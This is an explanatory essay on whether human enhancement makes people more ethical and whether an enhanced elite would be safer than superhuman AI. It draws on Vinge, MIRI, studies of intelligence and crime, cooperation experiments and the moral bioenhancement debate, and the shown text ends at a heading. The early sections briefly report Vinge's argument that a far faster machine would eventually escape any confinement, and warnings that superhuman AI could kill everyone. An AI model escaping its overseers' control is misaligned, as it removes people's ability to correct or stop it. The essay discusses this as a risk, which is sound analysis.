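# Does Enhancing Humans Make Them More Ethical, and Would an Enhanced Human Elite Be Safer Than Machines?

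## What is being compared, and where does the question come from?

Human enhancement, or augmentation, means using genes, drugs, devices or other technology to raise a human capacity above its normal level. Some people who fear that superhuman machines would escape human control propose enhancing human intelligence instead, since an enhanced person would presumably keep human sympathies. Others reply that people far more capable than their neighbours would not necessarily be kinder than a machine. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge raised both ideas in a March 1993 talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

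In *Technological Singularity*, a revised text of a talk, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce minds greater than human within about thirty years, and listed four ways it could happen. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People and computers might become so closely joined that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge called the approach that builds on people Intelligence Amplification. He liked it because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain, so extending a person should be easier than working out what a person is and then building one.

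Vinge also hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, because humans would at least take part in it, and AI seemed to him nearly uncontrollable. He argued that a machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually escape any confinement. Rules strict enough to bind it would make it weaker than machines without such rules, so competitors would build those instead.

By the end of the discussion, Vinge had given up most of that hope. He wrote that amplifying individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". The phrase is usually credited to him, but the longer version of the essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), attributes the point to an unnamed informal reviewer, a credit the shorter version omits. The longer version also says that even the egalitarian alternative, an Internet that wakes up along with all of humanity, can look like a nightmare.

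The argument behind the remark is evolutionary. Humans descend from millions of years of ancestors for whom losing a contest could be fatal, and Vinge thought this is why we still see competition "in a deadly light". Much of that deadliness may be out of date, since losers now tend to copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. But people still have the disposition, so amplifying a person also amplifies a mind that has it. Vinge concluded that a creature built from scratch, without this ancestry, "might possibly" be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

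This is a conjecture, and Vinge hedges it. It has a fairly obvious gap, because having no violent ancestors removes one reason for cruelty without supplying any reason for kindness, and the evolution that left people with violent tendencies also left them with parental love and sympathy for strangers. Vinge did not have in mind a machine that learns from human writing, as today's systems do, and might pick up some of those violent tendencies from it.

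A little later in the essay, Vinge raised a different worry. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, with the memory of their roots tempering whatever injustice followed. But a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wondered how much fellow-feeling it could have, looking back, for the person it started as. If it had little, memory of its roots might not temper the injustice very much. The danger here is that enhanced people stop being human enough, whereas in the passage about the elite it is that they remain too human.

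### What enhancement could mean in practice

Most of the debate concerns cognitive enhancement, which means improving intelligence, memory, attention or similar abilities. Moral enhancement is a separate project meant to improve people's motives or conduct. Either kind of enhancement may not bring the other. For example, a drug that improves memory may not make people more honest.

Humans might be enhanced in several ways. In embryo selection, a laboratory reads the DNA of each embryo a couple has produced through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and computes a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without altering any DNA. Gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo or of an adult's brain cells. Drugs act on the brain a person already has. Brain interfaces use electrodes to connect neurons to a computer,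 to another part of the same brain, or to somebody else's brain. Whole brain emulation, the most radical method, is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. An emulation would run on a machine, but it belongs on the human side of the comparison because it would be a copy of a person. The other side is the machine built from scratch (Vinge's "de novo" creature), an artificial mind that is neither a modified human brain nor a copy of one.

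These methods are at very different stages of development. Embryo selection is already a consumer product. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ ...*, reports that the New York company Nucleus Genomics charges about $6,000, on top of the cost of IVF, to score up to 20 embryos on IQ and other traits. The company's claimed 14-point difference is between the best and worst embryos in a batch, and one outside analysis put the advantage over an average embryo nearer to 5 points. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2026) holds that doctors should not use such tests to select nonmedical traits, including intelligence. Embryo editing is still at the laboratory stage. In June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, a Columbia University team under Dieter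 Egli described changing DNA at sites linked to cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin in one-cell embryos not intended for implantation. Most of the edited embryos became mosaics, with different genomes in different cells, and when the team delivered the editor as RNA, the embryos stopped developing. Egli's team called clinical use premature. The New York Times (2026) nonetheless reports that Nucleus will financially support the next stage of the work, and Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, describes a second company, Origin Genomics, that hopes to edit disease-causing genes. The remaining methods are less developed. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, dismisses existing cognitive drugs as too weak to matter, puts current brain implants at fewer than 10,000 connections where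 more than a million would probably be necessary, and notes that emulation first requires understanding the processes inside neurons that take more than about five seconds.

None of this amounts to the kind of elite Vinge's reviewer had in mind. In this debate, an enhanced elite means a minority of enhanced humans with far more ability, and so potentially far more power, than everyone else. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points on IQ tests, so a 5-point advantage is a third of a standard deviation. Benson-Tilsen aims to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that would occur by chance in about one in a trillion births.

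The arithmetic that is supposed to connect the two goes like this. A polygenic score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ has a correlation with IQ of √0.12, or about 0.35. Push a genome's score up by ten standard deviations, and the expected rise in IQ is a little over a third of that:

10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations ≈ 50 points

Choosing among one couple's embryos cannot get close to ten, because there are only a few embryos and siblings differ less than strangers do. A laboratory would have to assemble the genome by editing stem cells many times, selecting whole chromosomes, or running several rounds of selection in cultured cells before any child is conceived. Benson-Tilsen thinks assembling the genome is probably not very hard. The main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes are active, and nobody yet knows how to give such a cell the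 marks it needs to grow into a healthy baby. Even once that is solved, the baby would need years to grow up. Fifty points is also only about half of the stated goal, and that figure assumes that effects measured among ordinary people keep adding up in genomes unlike any that has existed.

For now, the enhanced elite is more hypothetical than capable machines. The question of who would belong to it is less remote. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford.

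### Alignment and orthogonality

Two terms from AI research recur throughout the argument, and both also apply to people. Alignment is the degree to which an agent's aims match those that its makers, or people generally, want it to have. Its makers may want different aims from those that people generally want. For example, enhanced officials who were perfectly loyal to the government that enhanced them would be aligned with their makers, but the rest of the population might have good reason to fear them. The alignment problem, as AI researchers use the phrase, is the unsolved technical problem of building a very capable machine whose aims reliably match the intended ones.

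The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent wants for its own sake. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, like the axes of a graph, and the thesis is so named because a mind's position on the axis of intelligence doesn't determine its position on the axis of goals. For example, a superb chemist may want to cure malaria or to poison a reservoir, and being good at chemistry doesn't settle which.

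People usually cite the orthogonality thesis to warn that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not necessarily work out for itself that it ought to be nice. But the thesis is about minds in general, so if it is true, intelligence would not guarantee that enhanced humans are nice either. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common each one is. Intelligence and kindness might still go together in the human population because of upbringing or biology, which is an empirical question. The thesis also doesn't imply that making a kind person cleverer would make them less kind. Someone who favours enhancement can accept the thesis and reply that the plan is to start with decent people and leave their goals alone.

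### Who proposes enhancement instead of superhuman AI

That is roughly the reply of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods. According to a summary of their position quoted in a discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. It should instead pursue cognitive enhancement, for example by uploading (whole brain emulation), and let the resulting smarter people work out alignment.

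MIRI gives its reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that compares alignment researchers to alchemists. Alchemists believed they were close to turning lead into gold, and they lacked the skill to tell that belief from knowledge. MIRI thinks alignment researchers are in the same position today, except that a mistake about superhuman AI could kill everyone. It therefore wants enhancement to produce people a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, who might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that such people might design better treaties and institutions, and that if they sped up medicine and science, there would be less excuse for rushing to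 build superhuman AI.

Critics of the proposal sometimes leave out its conditions. MIRI wants governments to shut down frontier AI development first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against AI companies. It calls the plan's prospects very uncertain and grants that people may reasonably worry about a power grab.

Others go further. Benson-Tilsen is convinced that creating much more intelligent humans is the only way forward for humanity. *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, goes furthest. It claims that superintelligent humans would solve the problems of alignment and control "by avoiding them entirely", provided they came before the machines. In March 2026, another post on the forum, *New cause area human intelligence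 amplification*, asked donors to fund the field. One commenter replied, much as the reviewer had objected in 1993, that "unaligned" superintelligent humans should be feared as much as unaligned AI and might be the greater risk, given human tribalism and bias. The hope also has a commercial version, without the fear of extinction. Komando quotes Nucleus's founder: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too."

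### Four claims that people run together

When somebody says that enhanced humans would be safer than machines, they may be relying on any of these:

- Enhancement improves character.
- Good character survives power.
- Human origin secures human values.
- Machines are worse.

These claims are easily mistaken for one another, but each can be true while the next is false. Suppose a government enhances two hundred of its scientists, and everyone who knows them agrees that the treatment has made them kinder. They could still become domineering after ten years of running the country, with nobody able to follow their reasoning, let alone overrule them. If they instead govern decently throughout, that speaks well of these two hundred people, whom the government presumably chose with care, but it doesn't show that everyone born human would have kept decent values through the same treatment. Even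 if every enhanced person did keep recognisably human values, those values would include loyalty to one's own side and a taste for revenge, and a machine with neither might treat outsiders better.

Vinge's worry about the elite concerns that last step. He assumed that enhanced humans would keep human nature because of their human origin, and this was what bothered him. MIRI accepts the same premise but draws the opposite conclusion, because it thinks humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that machines do not.

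Some of the claims also matter more than others. MIRI's plan needs enhancement to leave people's character undamaged, not to improve it. Evidence that clever people are no nicer than others would therefore weaken the case for the plan less than evidence that power corrupts good people, at least if the enhanced group ends up with power that nobody else can check. Evidence about humans alone cannot settle whether machines are worse, because an enhanced elite could behave very badly and still be the better of two bad outcomes. That is why the researcher Tom Davidson has asked whether a seizure of power by humans or by machines would be worse.

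## Are more intelligent people more ethical?

The evidence on whether cognitive enhancement improves character comes from people who already differ in intelligence, because nobody has yet made a large group of people much more intelligent and then watched how they behaved. On several measures, more intelligent people behave somewhat better. Their reasons matter as much as the size of the difference, because some would not apply to an enhanced elite.

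### Crime

The link between intelligence and ethical behaviour is clearest for crime, and much of the best evidence comes from the Nordic countries. For decades Sweden tested the intelligence of almost every young man at conscription, and it keeps a register of convictions. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by ...*, combined these records for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. The test put each man in one of nine bands, each half a standard deviation wide. Among the brothers in the data, men convicted of violent crime averaged 3.8 and the others averaged 5.2, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

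Frisell and colleagues compared brothers to test whether more intelligent boys commit less violence only because they tend to grow up in calmer or richer homes. If the home explained everything, the more intelligent of two brothers would be just as likely as the other to be convicted of a violent crime. The coefficient linking intelligence to violent convictions was −0.19 in the whole population, meaning that higher scores went with fewer convictions. It was −0.16 between half-brothers raised apart, −0.13 between half-brothers raised together and −0.10 between full brothers. So the link weakens as brothers share more of their background, but it does not disappear.

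The average full brother had a 6.6 per cent chance of a violent conviction. If intelligence itself caused the whole difference in convictions, raising a man's intelligence by two standard deviations would cut that chance to about 1.2 per cent using the population coefficient, or about 2.8 per cent using the coefficient for full brothers. The second number is probably too high, because random error in a test weakens the measured link more in comparisons between brothers than in comparisons between strangers. For a test as reliable as this one probably was, Frisell and colleagues would have expected a coefficient between −0.14 and −0.17 for full brothers even if family background made no difference. They concluded that family background explains part of the link but not most of it.

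That result is fairly impressive because other plausible causes of crime have failed the same test. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* covers more than 650,000 Finns. Each extra $15,000 of family income at age 15 was associated with a 23 per cent lower risk of arrest for violent crime, but the difference disappeared in comparisons between siblings.

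Comparing brothers in the Swedish data cannot rule out the influence of some other trait that runs in families about as strongly as intelligence does, such as impulsivity. The data also count only convictions, and Frisell and colleagues thought it likely that part of the link between intelligence and convictions exists because less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation. This second problem matters more for the enhancement debate, because an enhanced criminal might be very hard to catch. The offences counted were also ones like assault, robbery, threats and arson, which people who run countries seldom commit in person.

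Newer work is consistent with the basic finding. *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (Örebro University, 2025) describes a study of nearly 500,000 Swedish men who had a parent with a criminal conviction. Those with higher cognitive ability were less likely to be convicted themselves, and the same was true in the wider population.

It is less clear whether crime keeps declining at the highest levels of intelligence. In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (2015), Joseph Schwartz and colleagues used official records on Finnish men born in 1987. They found that crime fell mostly in a straight line as intelligence rose, with some sign of a curve at the very lowest and very highest levels. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, describes the curve at the top as a levelling-off or even a slight reversal. The Finnish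 data cover more than 20,000 men but only offences between the ages of 15 and 21, so they provide little evidence about the crimes of middle-aged professionals.

Stewart-Williams suggests that intelligent people commit less crime because they have more self-control, foresee consequences better and have more attractive alternatives. These advantages would keep someone from robbing a shop without making them care more about the shopkeeper.

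### Cooperation

Experiments on cooperation can separate foresight from kindness. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 792 participants for several experiments. In the main one, they gave people an intelligence test, sorted them into high-scoring and low-scoring groups without telling them why, and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma within their own group. In each round, two players chose separately whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round, the pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another together.

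The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring groups.

Incentives, rather than niceness, explain most of what the clever players did. A game with a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. A player who defects at the start gets 50 points in that round, but if the partner defects from then on, the other three rounds bring 25 points each, for an expected total of 125. A selfish player who thinks ahead will therefore cooperate if the partner is likely to do the same.

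Proto and colleagues also ran the game with only a 50 per cent chance of another round. The average game then lasts two rounds, and the advantage of lasting cooperation over early defection falls from 67 points to 21, which makes it riskier to cooperate with a stranger. Apart from one unusual session, the high-scoring groups now cooperated about as little as the low-scoring ones. When the experimenters asked players whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Agreeableness, the personality trait that includes altruism and trust, made people cooperate more at first, but its effect wore off, while the effect of intelligence lasted.

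The low-scoring players' mistakes were mostly in carrying out a plan. They were more likely to defect straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them two extra points immediately but lost them far more later. High-scoring players rarely did this, and they punished defectors at least as readily as low-scoring players did. When Proto and colleagues mixed people of different ability in the same sessions, cooperation rose among both the higher and the lower scorers and their earnings converged, so there was no sign that the higher scorers were exploiting the others.

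This is encouraging about how enhanced people might treat one another, but much less so about how they might treat people who cannot retaliate. If a partner kept cooperating no matter what, a player who always defected would expect 4 × 50 = 200 points, compared with 192 for cooperating. The same foresight that led players to cooperate would then lead them to defect. Only some concern for the partner would prevent this, and the more intelligent players in the experiment showed no more of it than the others.

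The players in these games also did not know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gave players this information. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In one version of a second game, where both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. Members of an enhanced elite would presumably know who was enhanced.

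### Personality and prejudice

If intelligence changed how much people care about others, the effect should appear in personality measures. Psychologists group three unpleasant traits as the dark triad. Narcissism involves feeling superior to others and wanting to dominate them. Machiavellianism involves cold manipulation and few firm moral standards. Psychopathy involves a lack of empathy and remorse, and impulsive, often criminal behaviour.

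*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies and found that intelligence had a correlation of −0.075 with psychopathy, 0.024 with Machiavellianism and 0.025 with narcissism, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero, though each rests on only about 15 studies. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) had earlier found no consistent relationship across 48 samples. O'Boyle and colleagues rejected both the "evil genius" hypothesis, that highly intelligent people tend to be exploitative, and the idea that less intelligent people manipulate others to compensate.

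Michels found that the small correlation between intelligence and psychopathy differs across parts of the trait. More intelligent people tend to be less impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal, but intelligence seems to have no connection with superficial charm, grandiosity or the tendency to manipulate. This fits the evidence on crime and cooperation quite well, since intelligent people are better at avoiding foolish behavior.

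The evidence isn't entirely settled. When Michels pooled the raw data from seven of the studies, covering 966 people, the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.32, much stronger than in the full meta-analysis. Michels gave the full meta-analysis more weight because it included many more studies. In the other direction, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* (2024) cites a more recent meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that did find a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

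Skill at reading other people is slightly different from intelligence. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025), a meta-analysis of empathy, reports that people high in psychopathy are somewhat worse at working out what others feel (a correlation of −0.23). The same tendency is weaker for Machiavellianism (−0.09), and there is no clear relationship for narcissism. This doesn't show that enhancing the skill would make people less callous, because the causation could easily run the other way. People who don't care what others feel have little reason to practise working it out, although a manipulator would find the skill useful.

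These results are moderately good news for MIRI's plan, since there is little evidence here that intelligence makes people colder. They are less encouraging for anyone who hopes that enhancement will make people warmer.

Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, found that people of higher and lower cognitive ability were about equally prejudiced, but against different groups. According to a press release on the study, *Cognitive ability varies, but prejudice is universal*, people who scored low on a test of verbal ability tended to dislike groups they saw as liberal or unconventional, such as atheists and gay people, and groups people have little choice about belonging to, such as ethnic minorities. People who scored high tended to dislike Christians, the military and big business. Hodson and Busseri, in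 *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, looked at racism, which is only one kind of prejudice. They analysed two British data sets covering 15,874 people and found that lower intelligence in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood, which they attributed to right-wing ideology and little contact with people from other groups.

Many people would say that disliking someone for their race is worse than disliking them for running an oil company. On that view, more intelligent people's dislikes are less bad, even if they dislike others just as much. But the finding is evidence against the hope that intelligence makes people even-handed towards those who are unlike them.

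### Does better reasoning widen moral concern?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning, done well and for long enough, pushes people to care about more people and animals. He compared it to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. People begin by defending their conduct to others in their own group. "Because it benefits me" will not persuade anyone else, so they have to appeal to principles that do not depend on who is speaking. Once they accept that their own interests don't count for more just because they are theirs, it becomes hard to explain why their tribe's interests should count for more than another tribe's, and eventually why an animal's suffering should not count at all.

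In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that a growing ability to think abstractly helped to reduce violence and win support for the rights of minorities, women and animals. Scores on intelligence tests rose a great deal over the twentieth century, especially on questions that require abstract thought, and Pinker argued that people who are used to such thinking find it easier to step outside their own point of view. If he is right, much more intelligent people might see moral mistakes that almost everyone now makes, just as people now see what was wrong with slavery.

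This is the best reason to expect enhancement to improve people's values. Its weak point is the assumption that people will act on their moral conclusions. Singer's argument is about what a consistent reasoner ought to conclude, but a person can conclude that eating meat is wrong and still eat it. Pinker's history has a further problem. Courts, trade, wealth and democracy all spread as test scores rose, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement reasoning produced.

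People can also use reasoning to justify what they already want. A clever person can usually find a principle that permits it, and may find one that convinces other clever people. Several Nazi leaders were intelligent and highly educated, and they had theories to justify what they did. MIRI hopes that sufficiently enhanced people would notice when they were rationalising, but greater intelligence also makes people better at rationalising, and it isn't obvious which ability would grow faster.

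If moral reasoning improves conduct, professors of ethics should behave better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years testing this. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) sets out what different theories predict. If reflection leads ethicists to moral truths and they act on them, they should behave better than other professors. If they adjust their principles to fit what they were already going to do, they should behave about the same. If skill at justification frees them to act on impulses they would otherwise have resisted, they should behave worse. If they discover moral truths but ignore them, they should hold stricter moral opinions than other professors but behave about the same.

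*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 measures, from voting and giving blood to answering students' emails and slamming doors at conferences. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8 per cent of 8,477 observations, and philosophers in other fields in 21.1 per cent of 9,568. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them, so any overall difference on these measures is probably small. Ethicists did worse on one measure. Of the philosophy books off the shelf at leading academic libraries, 8.5 per cent of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of the rest.

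In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, 60 per cent of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors. Ethicists were also much more likely than other philosophers to say that they gave at least 3 per cent of their income to charity. But when the researchers promised half of the people they surveyed a $10 donation to charity for replying, the offer made no difference to how many ethicists replied, while the response rate among other philosophers rose from 59 to 67 per cent.

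Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the survey with professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists held stricter views without behaving better or acting more consistently with their views, according to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*. The main exception was that the German-speaking ethicists were more likely than their colleagues to be vegetarian. This gives some support to Singer, who has probably done more than any other living philosopher to make meat a topic in ethics courses.

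These studies have limits. Professors of ethics may be no more intelligent than professors of metaphysics, so the comparison tests practice at moral reasoning rather than intelligence. Returning library books is also very different from deciding whether to invade a country. Still, the results most resemble the case in which people learn what they ought to do and then mostly behave as they did before. An enhanced elite could therefore have admirable moral opinions without being any safer.

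### How much a correlation could promise

Suppose that some moral trait, honesty for instance, correlates with intelligence at 0.1. That is slightly stronger than the correlation Michels found for psychopathy, though weaker than the link with violent crime. Suppose also that the whole correlation is causal, so that making someone more intelligent really does make them more honest. Enhancement then raises a group of ordinary people by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. Their expected honesty rises by

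0.1 × 2 = 0.2 standard deviations

If honesty follows a bell curve, half of the group were below average before the treatment, and about 42 per cent are still below the old average afterwards. A correlation of 0.1 means that intelligence accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in honesty, and the treatment leaves the other 99 per cent unchanged.

The main worry with an elite would be its worst members. About 2.3 per cent of people are more than two standard deviations below the average on any such trait. After the enhancement, 1.4 per cent of the group would fall below that level. If a government enhanced two hundred people chosen at random, it could expect about three very dishonest people among them instead of four or five, but those three would be 30 IQ points cleverer than before. Careful selection would do far more good than any side effect of the treatment on honesty.

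Benson-Tilsen's target is higher, at seven standard deviations. For that increase, the same sum gives a rise of 0.7 standard deviations, which would leave only 24 per cent below the old average. But the sum assumes that a relationship measured among ordinary people continues in a straight line far beyond them. The top band of the Swedish test starts only two standard deviations above the mean and includes everyone beyond that point. The Finnish line may already be bending at the top, and Frisell and colleagues found that their straight-line model fitted less well at the extremes. A relationship that holds across the ordinary range can fail beyond it. Taller people are on average somewhat stronger, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

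A correlation found among people who naturally differ in intelligence may also not hold when someone's intelligence is raised artificially. Part of the link between intelligence and good conduct probably comes from upbringing, and giving an adult a brain implant would not change how they were raised. A genetic edit or a drug could change a person's temperament as well as their intelligence, for better or worse, and researchers could not predict this from surveys of unenhanced people.

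Other causes of the link might have no further effect beyond a certain level of intelligence. A bright teenager who can expect a good career has little reason to steal cars, and a career twice as good would hardly reduce the temptation further. Foresight gives people a reason to behave well only while behaving badly would harm their own interests. This is not evidence that greatly enhanced people would behave worse than others, but it means that the Nordic registers cannot show that they would behave well, because every man in those registers lived among people, including the police, who were roughly as clever as he was.

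## Can people be made more moral directly?

Since raising intelligence would probably do little for character, one could try to raise kindness directly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought this idea through in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), long before anyone could attempt it, and found a problem that later writers have not fully solved.

Physiologists had begun to trace emotions to hormones, and Russell assumed for the sake of argument that kindly impulses also depended on them. He imagined a secret international society of physiologists kidnapping all the world's rulers on the same day and injecting them with a substance that made them benevolent. Lord Curzon would then wish Indian nationalists well, and the American government would wish its political prisoners well. But Russell thought the physiologists would do this only if they were already kind, so they would have to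 inject themselves first. Otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting army recruits with ferocity.

Russell thought a small ruling class in control of the state was more likely to use the injections to give its own children the disposition to command and the workers' children the disposition to obey. The officials in charge would have enormous power, and he saw no reason to expect them to have more sense than the people who ran education in 1924.

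The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) gives a modern version of the problem. A worldwide programme of moral enhancement would need rules. If people write the rules before they are treated, the rules will reflect their moral defects, but treating everyone before there are any rules seems rash.

The problem is less circular than it looks, because kindness comes in degrees and people sometimes want to be better than they are. A fairly decent group could therefore make a slightly better one. But Russell's point still makes it hard to rely on moral enhancement to reform people who already hold power, because they would be the ones ordering it. A government creating an enhanced elite would have obvious reasons to prefer loyalty over kindness.

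Ordinary people may not be keen either. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Douglas cites a survey that asked people which of 19 traits they would be willing to enhance. They were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

### The argument for urgency

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement makes moral enhancement urgent. Their critic John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the argument in five steps, which come to this:

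1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows smaller and smaller groups to harm millions of people, for example with biological weapons.
3. In a population of billions, somebody will want to do this, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be soon.
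5. So until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger.

They concluded that if safe and effective moral enhancement ever existed, it should be compulsory.

Harris attacks the first step with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 tackled a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people. In a few moments, he may have saved nine times as many people as a gunman had killed at Virginia Tech in 2007. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that such chances are very rare. Almost any driver could plough into a crowd today, but most will never have the chance to save that many lives. Harris also points to vaccines, but eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, and releasing the virus at the world's major airports would take far less time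 and skill. Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument on this step, because rescuers usually can't choose their moment as attackers can.

The third step is more of a problem for Persson and Savulescu. If one person in a million would use a weapon that could kill millions, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 such people. A treatment that reached all of them and reformed nine out of ten would still leave 800. As Harris notes, Persson and Savulescu think that even a very few such people pose an unacceptable risk, yet their remedy would only reduce the number. Harris adds, following the astronomer Martin Rees, that a merely incompetent person could also cause a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say they are claiming only that moral enhancement is necessary, not that it would be enough.

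A reliable treatment, if one existed, would do more to make a small enhanced elite safe than to protect the world from everybody in it. A random group of two hundred would include only four or five very dishonest people, and a treatment that worked on nine out of ten such people would more likely than not leave none.

Harris also objects that if society puts off cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, people will die of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay would hold back moral enhancement itself. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended waiting. They want research on both, with some of the improved brainpower used to develop moral enhancement.

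### Better reasoning and the freedom to do wrong

Harris does not object to making people better, but he thinks upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking are the methods that work. Racists, for instance, usually believe false things about other races. Education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism over the past century without drugs.

Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but point out that people often know what is right and fail to do it. The ethics professors who condemned eating meat but still ate it are a mild example. More knowledge would not obviously help someone who lacks the motivation to act on it.

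Harris's deeper worry is about freedom, because he thinks there is no virtue in doing what you cannot help doing. He cites Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, then a treatment that determines them to choose well leaves them as free as someone who is naturally good. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, then no treatment could fully determine it either. The second argument overlooks the possibility that a strong enough treatment might destroy that kind of freedom instead of being limited by it. The first is more convincing, since we wouldn't normally call a woman unfree because she could never bring herself to rob a pensioner.

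The argument went on for years, and much of it concerned the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defended it, arguing that it would protect victims and leave people a great deal of freedom. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questioned whether anything that removes the possibility of choosing to be good could count as moral enhancement. In their next reply, *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu granted that the God Machine would not count, but thought it might still be justified because freedom must be balanced against other values such as well-being.

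The objection that the God Machine takes away freedom is weakest if the machine is used only on people who would have great power over others. Airlines forbid pilots to drink before a flight, and few people think pilots lose anything important as a result. Someone who volunteered for an enhanced elite could reasonably accept a tighter restriction.

### Weakening bad emotions

Douglas makes a more modest proposal. Philosophers disagree about whether good conduct comes from reasoning or from feelings such as sympathy, so he looks for emotions that interfere with both, which he calls counter-moral emotions. His candidates are racial aversion and the impulse to violence. He imagines James, a judge who grew up among racists and knows that the feelings he acquired there still bias him against African-American defendants. James takes a drug that weakens the bias.

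Harris replies that feelings such as racial aversion rest on false beliefs, so the way to remove them is to correct the beliefs. But a therapist can reduce a patient's fear of spiders through gradual exposure without teaching the patient anything about spiders, and Douglas sees no reason why racial aversion should be different. The drug would help James do what he already thinks is right, so it doesn't seem to make him less free.

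In *Propranolol Reduces Implicit Negative Racial Bias* (2012), Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or 40 milligrams of propranolol, a heart drug that dampens the body's response to fear. The propranolol group showed less bias on a test of how quickly people pair black and white faces with good and bad words, but the groups' stated opinions about race did not differ. The study was small, and reaction times are a poor guide to how someone treats people, so it falls far short of showing that the drug would make a judge fairer.

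### Oxytocin and trust

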